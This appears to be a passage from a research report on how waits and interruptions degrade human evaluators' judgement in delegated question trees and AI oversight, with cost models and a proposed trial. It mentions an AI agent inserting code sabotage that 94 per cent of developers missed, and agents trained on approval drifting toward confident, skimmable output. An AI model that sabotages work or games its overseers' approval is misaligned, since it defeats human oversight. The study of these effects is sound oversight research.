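A developer can learn from an alert that an agent has stopped, but not whether its approach was sensible, and an agent that seems busy may be working on the wrong thing. One participant felt a tendency to keep moving forward and was less likely to ask follow-up questions. Two others said that when they had no tool, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they switched, which helped them remember it. They did this less when they had an automatic summary. Another described the experience as "giving up my internal representation".

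This complicates the case for a good written state. In the relay experiments and the studies of judges, reconstruction looked like pure waste, but some of it helped these developers keep enough understanding to intervene. Parnin and Rugaber mention a related finding, that written notes help people recall what they were doing but leave them with less of the surrounding detail than mental notes do. Evaluators surely shouldn't have to reconstruct everything by hand. But an automatic summary can cover only what passed between the evaluator and her agents, so it would miss her doubt over the hospital, which she never told them about. She would have to add that herself, and might be less inclined to if the summary already looked complete.

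Running more agents also leaves more work unfinished at once, which causes delays of its own, as it did in Milan.

### Confidence in work that contains a hidden mistake

When the agent reports back, the person has to decide whether to accept its work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people do this. They gave 36 people who knew some Python programming six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail in two more, and contained a mistake that the check didn't catch in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

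Participants found and fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident after misses as after successes, and their confidence hardly fell in the second half of the session, although by then they had seen how their first three solutions had done. The proportion who fixed the mistake ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. If evaluators are similar, a supervisor can't use their confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck.

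Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. Sixteen people fixed one hidden mistake and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking nearly a point higher on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were only useful for comparing the same person's tasks, since some people gave higher ratings than others. Successful cases also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but part of that difference must be the time needed to fix the mistake.

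When people missed a mistake, it was usually because they hadn't tested for the right risk, not because they misread the evidence. In 29 of the 43 cases, they ran only the required check or repeated a general one, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested a specific risk, but the wrong one. In another five, their test exposed the mistake, but they didn't see what the result meant. In the remaining four, they recognised the mistake but failed to fix it. One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would look fine, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would give a balance above zero. Only someone who thought about refunds would try the second test.

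The five participants who had the evidence in front of them most resemble the evaluator who forgets her rule about dropouts and calls a departure from the plan minor. They made the same kind of error, although the researchers didn't vary the waits or interrupt anyone. So when an evaluator misjudges a subanswer after a pause, the pause may not be the cause. Finding out would require comparing evaluators who paused with evaluators who didn't.

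More generally, the wait is likely to cause harm earlier, by making the evaluator forget what she meant to ask. Most participants failed because they never thought of the right question, but she has already thought of one, in her doubt about the hospital. If she forgets it, she will run a general check and feel confident, as most participants did, and she probably won't notice the difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when the automatic check had failed on the task just before, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The experiment can't show whether an hour's wait would make an evaluator less suspicious the way one good result did.

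The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the mistakes, so the 39 per cent success rate shouldn't be applied directly to evaluators. Success rates rose with programming skill, from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among the most advanced. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers with a similar result, in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code.

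### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

All these experiments lasted a couple of hours at most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the longer-term effects are worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than people can read and repeatedly ask for permission to continue, so people begin to approve without looking closely. Because the agent does the work, people also get less practice and gradually lose the skill they need to recognise mistakes. Serious failures are rare, so when one occurs, the overseer is out of practice and probably not paying attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

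The paper also describes an effect specific to AI. Developers often train models on people's approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training can make agents produce more of it, which makes careful checking even harder. An evaluator who returns from a wait with only a vague memory of her doubts would give this kind of approval. Her verdict on the drug report would then affect later reports too.

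This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it rests largely on research about other kinds of automation and on users' self-reports. The programming study offers little support for it. People with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden mistakes, and participants improved from 28 to 51 per cent between the first and second halves of the session. But the study isn't strong evidence against the argument either, because an hour is too short for anyone to lose a skill, and participants had seen the results of their earlier work, which evaluators seldom do.

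One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise. To a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, they reply that tools can help, but explanations and logs are useful only to someone with the attention to examine them. The ParallelPilot trial fits this reply well, because participants knew much more about what their agents were doing but felt hardly more able to correct them.

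Some of the proposed remedies would also help with waiting. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. If the evaluator writes "reject if the plan treats dropouts differently" before she sends her question, the note helps her resist a confidently worded subanswer and resume her reasoning when it arrives. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work before asking for a review, which would reduce interruptions.

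The paper also recommends compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, and dividing long-running oversight into shifts. These may well keep people alert, but each can make an evaluator stop in the middle of a judgement or pass it to a colleague. An evaluator who takes over a report halfway through is in much the same position as the programmers in Ought's relay. An organisation that adopts these measures should at least try to schedule breaks and shift changes between reports.

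## What the cases imply for a tree of questions

An evaluator who delegates three checks on a drug report has at most three waits. If her assistants delegate parts of those checks in turn, the waits multiply, and with them the chances that somebody forgets something. How much each wait costs is hard to say, because the pauses in the seven cases were so different:

| Case | Length of pause | Filled or empty | Same person returns | Written state | Effect on time | Effect on errors |
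|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's trees and relays | Minutes; over two months in one tree | Mostly filled | Seldom | Notes, subanswers, code | 6 to 24 times as long in the trees, from all causes | Not measured; one bug outlasted a chain of 41 people |
| Video recorder | 3 to 58 s | Mostly filled | Yes | Card with the show's details | First click 0.6 s later | 2% after 3 s, 10% after 58 s |
| UNRAVEL | 2.8 to 30 s | Filled | Yes | The rules, but not one's place | At most 0.3 s after short pauses | Up 2.3 points after 2.8 s, 4.0 after 4.4 s |
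| Reading and essays | 15 s to 1 min | Filled | Yes | The text or outline | Seldom measured | 1.8 fewer answers right out of 16; essays 0.6 points worse out of 6 |
| Doctors and scans | 38 s to 2.2 min; days for test results | Filled | Usually | Scan, draft report, patient's record | From nothing to 2.3 min | No clear rise on scans; many test results never followed up |
| Judges | Six weeks to nine months | Filled | Yes | Case file and notes | Cases 111 days shorter under the new schedule | Unclear |
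| AI agents | About 75 s | Both | Yes | The agent's output | Not measured | Not measured |

The length of the pause explains little about how many errors people made. An interruption of 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors in UNRAVEL, while students who stopped reading a chest scan to spend a minute on hard equations missed no more nodules than those given easier ones. What people could see when they returned to the task seems to matter more.

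Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, give the figures behind that doubling. Sequence errors rose from 2.0 to 4.3 per cent after the 2.8-second interruptions and from 1.8 to 5.8 per cent after the 4.4-second ones. Students responded 0.3 seconds more slowly after the longer interruptions and no more slowly after the shorter ones. Most earlier studies had found a clear delay and no extra errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the screens in those studies gave people more information, so they could take time to work out where they had been. The UNRAVEL students had the rules on a sheet of paper beside the computer, but nothing recorded their place, so taking longer wouldn't have helped them much.

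That explanation fits several other cases. The chest scan was still there when the students came back, and they searched for longer without missing more. Judges reread their notes. One programmer in Ought's relay sometimes needed the whole ten-minute turn to read what earlier players had left. The essay writers whom Foroughi and colleagues interrupted are an exception, because extra time didn't help them. The evaluator who forgets her doubt about the hospital may be in the same position, because she has no reason to look at the table of results again even though it is still in the report.

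### Counting the waits

Suppose everyone who delegates sends three subquestions, and delegation goes three levels deep. The evaluator sends three, the three people who receive those send nine, and the nine people who receive those send 27, whose recipients answer without delegating. So 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 people delegate, and they send 39 subquestions in total. Asking one at a time means 39 waits, while batching reduces this to 13, one for each person who delegates.

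In general, let b be the number of subquestions per question, L the number of levels of delegation, D the number of people who delegate, and N the number of waits. Then

D = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(L−1) = (b^L − 1) / (b − 1)

N = bD when people ask one at a time, and N = D when they batch

For b = 1 the fraction doesn't work, and D is L. Asking questions one at a time always produces b times as many waits.

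Three subquestions per question is a reasonable guess. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, the larger trees averaged 4.2 steps, or about 3.2 subclaims under each main claim. The total of 39 subquestions is also close to the 42 in Ought's two-month tree, which had about 4.5 assignments per question. Some of those assignments probably went to the experts who proposed answers rather than to the judges, so a real tree may involve more handoffs than the formula counts.

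### Three minutes and two per cent

Let r be the minutes of reconstruction per return, and q the chance that a return leads to an error that nobody catches. If the errors are independent,

added labour = rN

chance of at least one uncaught error = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With r at three minutes and q at 2 per cent, the results are:

| | One at a time | Batched |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 39 | 13 |
| Added labour | 117 minutes | 39 minutes |
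| Chance of at least one uncaught error | 55% | 23% |
| Average number of uncaught errors | 0.78 | 0.26 |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either of them in a tree of questions. The closest evidence for the 2 per cent figure is the rise of 2.3 percentage points after the shorter UNRAVEL interruptions. Altmann and colleagues also found that the extra errors all came on the first step after an interruption, with no sign of harm on the next four, which partly justifies counting one chance of error per return. The evidence for three minutes is weaker. Radiologists took 2.3 minutes longer over a case after their first telephone call, and part of that was probably the call itself.

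When people ask questions one at a time, only one person in the whole tree is working at any moment, so the 117 minutes of labour also delay the verdict by 117 minutes. With batching, the nine people at the lowest level of delegation can all catch up at once, then the three above them, then the evaluator. Reconstruction then delays the verdict by only nine minutes, provided that everyone is free when the answers arrive.

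A single value of r for the whole tree is unrealistic, though, because the waits get longer towards the top. Suppose each of the 40 people needs ten minutes for their own work. If they ask their subquestions one at a time, the lowest delegators wait 10 minutes for each subanswer, those above them wait 49 minutes, and the evaluator waits 166 minutes for each of her three. With batching, the waits at these three levels are 10, 23 and 36 minutes. The evaluator also has the most to keep track of, and Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) point out that demanding tasks are harder to resume. An r of three minutes may therefore be too high for the 27 waits at the bottom and far too low for the evaluator's.

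Batching could also make each return harder, since three subanswers arrive together. With these inputs, batching would still save labour as long as each batched return took less than nine minutes. Frequent returns may also be quicker than rare ones. Monk and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people resumed the video-recorder task faster when interruptions were more frequent, perhaps because they learned to keep rehearsing. This saving may not carry over to a tree of questions, because someone waiting 49 minutes can't rehearse the way someone who expects to return within seconds can.

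### Errors with a common cause

The formula for errors assumes that people make mistakes independently. Ought's film reviews give a reason to doubt this. In the analysis that Ought examined most closely, judges accepted 9 of 25 false claims, and in 8 of those 9 they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. A step passed only if roughly three quarters of its judges gave it better than even odds, so when a false one passed, most of its judges must have been wrong. None of them had been waiting for anything, so these errors didn't come from resuming after a pause. But a gap in the evidence that nearly everyone overlooks is probably also easy to forget.

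Shared causes change the estimate a good deal. Suppose one tree in five concerns a confusing report, on which every return has a 10 per cent chance of an uncaught error, and the other four trees produce no errors. The average is still 2 per cent per return, but the chance that a given tree contains an error falls from 55 to 20 per cent when people ask one question at a time, and from 23 to 15 per cent when they batch. Batching therefore reduces the chance of an error much less, although it still cuts the average number of errors in a tree about a confusing report from 3.9 to 1.3.

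Shared causes of error also make voting less effective. In 2019, Ought planned to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote. If three people resume each question independently, each with a 2 per cent chance of the same error, a majority makes that error only about 0.12 per cent of the time. The chance of an error somewhere in 39 returns then drops to between 4 and 5 per cent, but resuming takes three times the labour. If all three overlook the same missing evidence, voting doesn't correct the error.

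### Errors that never reach the verdict

A person who receives a bad subanswer may notice the error. If everyone catches half of the errors made below them, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 34 per cent for one-at-a-time questions and 13 per cent for batched ones. Neither chance falls by quite half, partly because nobody checks the evaluator's own errors.

Guessing that people catch half of the mistakes is generous. People who checked an AI agent's code found and fixed 39 per cent of the hidden mistakes, even with the code in front of them. Nobody caught the bug in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Someone higher up the tree usually sees only an answer. A wrong figure may look odd, but "the analysis matches the plan" reads the same whether or not the assistant remembered to check the dropouts.

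Many errors also make no difference. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found no overall decline in the quality of interrupted people's choices, and attributes this to people remembering some of what they had learned and combining it with what they learned afterwards. If half of the uncaught errors leave the verdict unchanged, q falls to 1 per cent for errors that matter, and the chance of at least one such error is 32 per cent when people ask questions one at a time and 12 per cent when they batch them.

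The way subanswers combine determines how many errors are harmless. Ought used a weakest-link rule, under which a claim counts as true only if every step in its tree passes. One step that wrongly fails is enough to reject a true claim, while a step that wrongly passes changes the result only if all the others pass. In the film-review experiment, the rule rejected 12 of the 24 true claims but still accepted those 9 false ones.

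When an evaluator forgets a doubt, she passes a step she should have failed. If the drug report has five serious faults, she can forget one and still reject it for the other four. But if its only fault is that one hospital supplies most of the effect, forgetting it will lead her to accept the report. So the errors that waiting causes are most likely to matter for reports with only one serious fault, which are also the reports where she is most needed.

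### When one answer decides the next question

Batching requires people to know all their subquestions in advance, but often they will know only some. If each person sends one subquestion, reads the answer and then sends the other two together, there are 26 waits, 78 minutes of reconstruction and a 41 per cent chance of an uncaught error. In general, with s rounds of questions per person, the number of waits is N = sD.

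A more serious problem is that people who ask one at a time can stop early, as the evaluator might if the trial turned out not to be randomised. Suppose each subanswer has a one-in-three chance of settling the question it belongs to. This is an assumption, but it lies between the 29 per cent of first hearings and the 37 per cent of second hearings that ended a case in Rome. Each person who delegates then asks 2.1 subquestions on average instead of 3. The reduction compounds at each level, because a subquestion that nobody asks has no subquestions of its own, and the tree shrinks from 39 subquestions to an average of 16.

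| With early stopping possible | One at a time | Batched |
|---|---|---|
| Subquestions asked | 16 | 39 |
| Waits | 16 | 13 |
| Reconstruction | 48 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Chance of at least one uncaught error | 27% | 23% |
| Total labour, at ten minutes per question | 218 minutes | 439 minutes |
| Time until the verdict | 218 minutes | 49 minutes |

Batching has lost nearly all of its advantage in reconstruction and errors, and it now takes twice as much labour because people answer 23 subquestions that nobody needed. It still produces a verdict in under an hour, while the other method takes more than three and a half hours. If AI agents do the lower levels cheaply, the wasted subquestions hardly matter and the speed is worth having. If specialists do them, the wasted labour may be a far greater loss than the forgetting would have been.

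### Low and high values

The next table changes one input at a time in the original tree, where people need every subquestion. It shows the resulting minutes of reconstruction and the chance of at least one uncaught error.

| Input | Value | One at a time | Batched | Nearest support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All as before | | 117 min, 55% | 39 min, 23% | |
| Subquestions per question | 2 | 42 min, 25% | 21 min, 13% | None |
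| | 6 | 774 min, over 99% | 129 min, 58% | The most questions that Ought's judges could ask |
| Levels of delegation | 1 | 9 min, 6% | 3 min, 2% | People who delegate directly to AI agents |
| | 4 | 360 min, 91% | 120 min, 55% | The deeper trees that Ought hoped to test |
| Reconstruction per return | 15 s | 10 min, 55% | 3 min, 23% | Students searching chest scans |
| | 10 min | 390 min, 55% | 130 min, 23% | The slowest handovers in the relay |
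| Uncaught error per return | 0.5% | 117 min, 18% | 39 min, 6% | None |
| | 10% | 117 min, 98% | 39 min, 75% | Video recorder, after 38 s or more |

Some of this support is weak. The ten-minute figure comes from people reading a stranger's notes, so it is probably too high for someone returning to her own work after a short wait. It could be too low after a long wait, and it could not have exceeded ten minutes, because a relay turn ended then whether or not the player had caught up. For small pages the true figure may be well under three minutes, since Ought (2018) generally allowed people only 90 seconds for all their work on a page.

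The 10 per cent error rate is also doubtful because it counts wrong first clicks, which a student could correct a second later, and includes clicks that would have been wrong without any interruption. No case gives a number for the low value. The chest-scan result would put the rate near zero, but only for things still on the screen.

With every input at its low value, an evaluator asks two subquestions, loses half a minute and has a 1 per cent chance of an uncaught error. If every input is at its high value and people ask one subquestion at a time, there are 1,554 returns and 259 hours of reconstruction, and an error is practically certain. This range is too wide to forecast the time lost or the risk of error in a particular tree. Much of the range comes from the size of the tree. A fourth level of delegation roughly triples the number of returns, which adds more labour than doubling the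 time each return takes.

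## Designing and testing an evaluation with waits

The designer of an evaluation can decide how often people stop and what they find when they return, though nobody can forecast how much waiting will impair work on a particular tree of questions. The seven cases suggest eight rules for making these decisions. All are inferred from other kinds of work, and each has a drawback.

### Before the evaluator stops

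An evaluator should send subquestions that don't depend on one another at the same time. She may forget something each time she returns from a wait, and batching cut the waits in the last section's tree from 39 to 13. However, she may turn out not to need some of the answers. With the drug report, she can avoid most of this waste by first asking whether the trial assigned patients at random. If it did, she sends her other two subquestions together and waits twice instead of three times.

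Stopping at the end of a step is also better, because there is least to hold in mind then. Hard sums slowed students in the middle of a Tower of London puzzle but had no reliable effect between puzzles. But if the evaluator finishes a step before sending a question, the answer comes back later. She can avoid this delay by sending the question as soon as she thinks of it and reading on to the end of the section on dropouts. She can then take the 15 quiet seconds that helped the SAT readers.

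Before turning to anything else, the evaluator should write down her current view, the checks she hasn't finished and what each possible answer would change. In *Tasks Interrupted*, Leroy and Glomb (2018) tested a similar step, a "ready-to-resume" plan. People who expected to return to an unfinished task under time pressure kept thinking about it and did worse at the interrupting task. Briefly planning their return prevented this. According to the University of Washington (2018), even a minute of planning is enough, and the two experiments on the plan had 66 and 44 students. Those who wrote a plan made better decisions about résumés they read during the interruption and remembered more of them.

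So an evaluator who works on a second report during a wait will probably judge that report better if she has written a note about the first. The studies didn't test whether the note also helps with the first report. It could even make her remember less of the first report without looking at the note, since someone who stops thinking about a task also stops rehearsing it. In that case, the note has to contain whatever she would otherwise have kept in mind.

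### A note for the drug report

Suppose the evaluator has learned that the trial did assign patients at random. She has read half the report and is about to wait for the answers to her other two questions. Her note might look like this:

| Prompt | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Stopped at | End of the dropouts section. Table of results by hospital open but not worked through. |
| Current view | 60% that the claim holds. Main reason against: one hospital may supply most of the effect. |
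| Settled | Patients assigned at random (assistant's answer, not checked). |
| Still to check | The fall in blood pressure without that hospital. Why more patients left the drug group. |
| Asked | Does the analysis treat dropouts as the registered plan says? Is the 9-point figure in the cited source? |
| What the answers would change | Dropouts treated differently from the plan: reject. Smaller departures: carry on. Figure not in the source: reject unless the real one is close to 9. |
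| Next | Work through the hospital table before opening the replies. |

The entries about the hospital matter most, because neither reply will remind her of it. Writing "not worked through" keeps her from counting the table as a finished check, and by writing down what the answers would change, she commits to a standard before she sees the replies.

The note is about a hundred words long and takes two or three minutes to type. If reconstruction takes three minutes per return, as assumed in the last section, a note like this may save no time, and its value would have to come from preventing errors. Before a one-minute wait, she should write only the unfinished checks and the rule about dropouts. Software can fill in the page she stopped at and the questions she asked. The rest probably belongs in a plain text box with these prompts beside it, because few programmers used the structured task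 list in their editor.

### During the wait and on return

An evaluator needs enough other work to fill her waits, and no more. If each case takes *w* hours of work before a wait of *W* hours, she can stay busy with

1 + W / w

open cases. In the earlier example, each report needed an hour of work, a two-hour wait and another hour of work, so she can use three. With three open, she finishes three reports in six hours. With two, she finishes two in five hours and sits idle for one of them. A fourth would only make the others late, as extra cases did in Milan. She might still prefer two and accept the idle hour if all the reports are about blood-pressure drugs and she is likely to mix them up.

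When a subanswer arrives, it should appear beside the evaluator's question and her reason for asking it, to remind her of her argument as well as the fact she wanted. The assistant can see part of that reason too, since it will answer better if it knows that she cares about dropouts. But she shouldn't reveal which answer would make her reject the report, because that could slant the reply.

The evaluator's page should still be open where she left it, because students resumed the Tower of London puzzle more slowly when the disks had changed colour. However, people may memorise less when they know they can look again. Morgan, Patrick and Tiley (2013), in *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy*, gave people a copying task and made the original easy or hard to consult. A five-second pause before an interruption helped most when the original was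 hard to consult. Participants in that group also spent more of the pause looking at the original and remembered it better afterwards. The evaluator can safely rely on the screen for the hospital table, but not for her own conclusions about it.

Software should remind the evaluator about subanswers she hasn't opened, and should ask for a reason if she tries to give a verdict while one is still outstanding. She can't rely on memory for this, as the hospitals that lost track of test results show. But every reminder interrupts her, so it should wait until she finishes a step in her other work. If an assistant is slow, requiring a reason can also delay the verdict, though only until she writes a sentence explaining why she can do without the answer.

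If a wait lasts weeks, a fresh evaluator may do about as well as the original one, who would have to reread most of the report anyway. The closest recent evidence comes from AI coding agents. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped agents partway through programming tasks and gave the work to successors. Successors who received notes or a record of what the first agent had done typically took 20 to 59 per cent fewer steps than those who received only the code. The effect on how many tasks they solved was smaller and depended on the model. If people are similar, good notes save a fresh evaluator time more reliably than they improve the result.

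When one evaluator hands a case to another, any doubts left out of the note are lost, and writing for a stranger takes practice. Ought found that its relay players usually needed several attempts before they learned to focus on leaving the next person in a better position, rather than making as much progress as they could themselves. The original evaluator should therefore keep the case when the wait is a few hours.

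### Anchoring on one's own note

The current view is the entry most likely to do harm. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a blog post, describes an experiment by O'Brien and Ellsworth in which people read a police file and named a suspect halfway through. Nearly everyone named the obvious one. The second half of the file pointed more strongly to someone else, but they still tended to suspect the person they had named. An evaluator who writes "the claim probably holds" after reading half a report might likewise keep believing it even if the other half points against it.

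Some of that could come from meeting one suspect first, whether or not anyone writes a name down. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* separates the effect of order from the effect of making an early judgement. People followed a stream of evidence and gave an estimate at the end. When they only had to make an unrelated response partway through, they gave more weight to the later evidence. When they had to make a judgement partway through, they gave more weight to the earlier evidence and were less sensitive to what followed, especially if it contradicted their judgement. A subanswer is later evidence of this kind for an evaluator who makes a judgement before the wait.

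Intermediate judgements can also push people the other way. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes experiments in which people who saw a negative item and then a positive one rated the positive item more highly if they had also rated the negative one. So an evaluator who has written down a low opinion of the report might overreact to a reassuring reply. It is hard to predict from these simple tasks which effect would be stronger.

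The evaluator's judgment may depend a lot on who chooses what she looks at next. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* found that people who had made a choice then gathered more information about the option they had chosen, particularly if they were confident. They then tended to keep their choice even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters decided what information participants saw. This is a reason to settle the list of remaining checks before the wait, so that she looks at the hospital table whatever she has come to believe about the drug.

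Writing down her view also helps the evaluator resist a confident but mistaken subanswer. Fogliato (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing an AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer therefore made them more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

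An evaluator's first answer doesn't seem to anchor her heavily, at least when she has only just formed it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave their own first assessment only slightly more weight than the AI's advice, and relied on the advice more under time pressure. In *Confirmation bias*, people recorded a guess before questioning a model, and the probability they gave to the model's answer still rose from 53 to 81 per cent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges recorded an answer before reading a debate between two AIs, and their accuracy then rose from 41 to 58 per cent. Neither of the last two experiments had a comparison group that didn't record a first answer, so they can't show how much that answer held people back. An evaluator who has spent an hour on a report is probably more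 attached to her view than someone who has just guessed.

On balance, the evaluator's view is worth recording before a long wait, provided she states it as a probability and includes the best reason against it. O'Brien and Ellsworth found that people who listed reasons why their suspect might be innocent showed less bias. The software could first show her the unfinished checks and her rule about dropouts, and hide her 60 per cent estimate until she has read the replies.

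### Whether an AI evaluator avoids the problem

An AI evaluator that does nothing else while it waits returns to exactly the same text, however long it waits. It can have problems if it does other work in the same conversation. Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Switch-SWE* with seven AI coding agents and 200 programming tasks from 19 software projects.

The agents received each task as a series of requests, with later ones adding to earlier ones. An agent worked through the series without a break in one session, and in the other it also received requests for four more unfinished tasks from the same project between those for the main task. The median interrupted session had 22 requests and three returns to the main task. Every task had its own folder, so the agent's earlier work was still there when it came back. Hidden tests scored only the main task.

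On average, the agents solved 45.7 per cent of the tasks without interruption and 34.2 per cent with the interleaved work, a fall of 11.5 percentage points. The fall ranged from 6.0 to 15.0 points across agents. Claude Opus 5 did best without interruptions, at 53.5 per cent, and GLM-5.3 did best with them, at 43.0 per cent. In one failure, an agent planned to hand in its changes from every folder instead of just the main task's. In another, an agent added a later feature but left an earlier requirement unmet, much as the evaluator might skip a check.

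Forgetting may not explain the whole fall. The interrupted sessions were much longer, and an agent that ran out of time could continue at most three times in a session, so other tasks may have used up time that the main one needed. Chang and colleagues also chose the tasks partly based on earlier runs, so the fall might differ for randomly selected tasks. The fall was larger when the other tasks concerned distant parts of the project (14.9 points) than when they concerned nearby parts (8.1), but the two groups contained different main tasks, so distance may not be the cause. People recalling a text, by contrast, did worse when the interruption continued the same subject.

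Chang and colleagues built a module for the OpenCode platform to help agents resume tasks. When a request arrives, the module's router uses a second AI model to identify which task it belongs to and removes the history of unrelated tasks from what the agent reads. If the router's confidence is below 0.8, it removes nothing. The module also has a memory, in which the second model keeps a running record of each task's goal, constraints, progress and unfinished work, with references to the original messages. When the agent returns to a task, it reads the user's original requests, the latest exchanges and this record, which replaces the older exchanges.

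| Tasks solved on OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without interruptions, no module | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| With interruptions, no module | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| With interruptions, router only | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| With interruptions, router and memory | 47.0% | 48.5% |

The module recovered 15.5 points for one model and 5.5 for the other, nearly all they had lost. About two thirds of the gain came from the router alone, so the agents' main problem was having too much material in context. The simplest precaution for an AI evaluator is therefore to give each report its own conversation, which the benchmark deliberately ruled out. Human evaluators could also copy the way the memory separates what the user required and what the agent observed from what the agent merely claimed. The sample note does this by marking randomisation as an assistant's unchecked answer.

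AI models can anchor on their own notes too. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then usually gave it advice and asked again. The model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. An operator can easily fix this by deleting the provisional verdict from the model's conversation, which isn't possible with a person's memory.

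An AI evaluator can thus avoid most of the drawbacks of waiting. This does not show that it can replace the person, because somebody still has to decide whether to trust its verdicts. The debates that helped people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

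### Waits in published oversight experiments

Recent experiments with human judges mostly avoid waits. Carro and colleagues used debates that the AI debaters had already finished, so their judges could read them without waiting. Some judges then discussed the case in groups for 3 to 10 minutes, which barely changed accuracy. The main results don't cover pauses.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one finished debate about a detective story in a session of about 15 minutes. The judges' only wait was for a timer that kept each speech on the screen for a minimum time, which stopped people from skimming. They stayed on the case during this wait, with the speech still in front of them.

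In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people questioned a model live for about seven minutes per question. The model's replies presumably took seconds, and the description of the method includes no breaks. People who had first read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, though not overall. This is another reason for the sample note to include the case against the evaluator's current view.

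An older experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), came much closer to real delegation. In 413 sessions, a judge questioned either two opposing debaters or a single consultant about a story the judge hadn't read. Participants could take their turns at any time, although the researchers also set aside hours each week when they asked debaters to be online together. Judges must have had waits of very different lengths. They reached the right answer 84 per cent of the time with human debaters and 74 per cent with a human consultant.

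Judges can do well despite waits, at least with good support. On every turn, the judge wrote up to 750 characters of questions or interpretation and gave a probability for each answer, which amounts to a short suspension note. The whole transcript stayed on screen, with the quotations in story order. But debates lasted only 2.7 rounds on average, and the summary statistics cover rounds, characters and quotations but not how long judges were away.

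Waiting could cause some of the mistakes the judges made. In 38 per cent of the debates they got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25 per cent, they had ended the debate after one round. Michael and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of another round may have discouraged judges from continuing. Having to come back later would presumably discourage them more, so the prospect of a wait could lead them to stop too early. The researchers have released their data, and if these include the time of each turn, someone could check whether judges did worse after longer gaps. Hard debates probably took longer, though, so the comparison would have the same weakness as the studies of emergency doctors.

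### A trial that would measure the cost

To avoid that weakness, researchers have to assign the waits at random. Participants would judge short research reports and send one subquestion about each. Everyone would get the same prepared reply, which the software would release at once, after one minute, after ten minutes or the next day. Half the participants would write a note like the one above. The one-minute and ten-minute waits would be either empty or filled with another report. The day-long wait would always be filled, because participants can't sit idle for a day. These six wait conditions, each with and without the note, make twelve groups.

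Half the reports should be sound, since otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Specialists should plant one serious flaw in each of the others that a careful reader can notice before the wait. The reply should bear on the flaw in some reports and be unrelated to it in others, as with the odd hospital. If waiting does harm by making evaluators forget, accuracy should drop mainly for flaws that the reply doesn't mention.

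Asking participants before the wait whether they had noticed the flaw would be a mistake, because answering is a way of making a note. A separate group could stop at that point and list their doubts, which would show how many people notice each flaw. Participants without notes should get the same two or three minutes to go over the report, since extra thinking time may help by itself. The empty waits would have to take place in a laboratory, because people at home will pick up their phones.

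The trial has to be large. Suppose accuracy is 80 per cent without a wait, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 75 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of judgements in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)²

n = 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. The second bracket reflects how much right-or-wrong verdicts vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the fall that researchers want to detect roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. In an experiment with 369 people, Liu and colleagues found that four rhetorical tricks together moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side using them. The separate estimates ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the sample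 was too small for any of them to be statistically significant.

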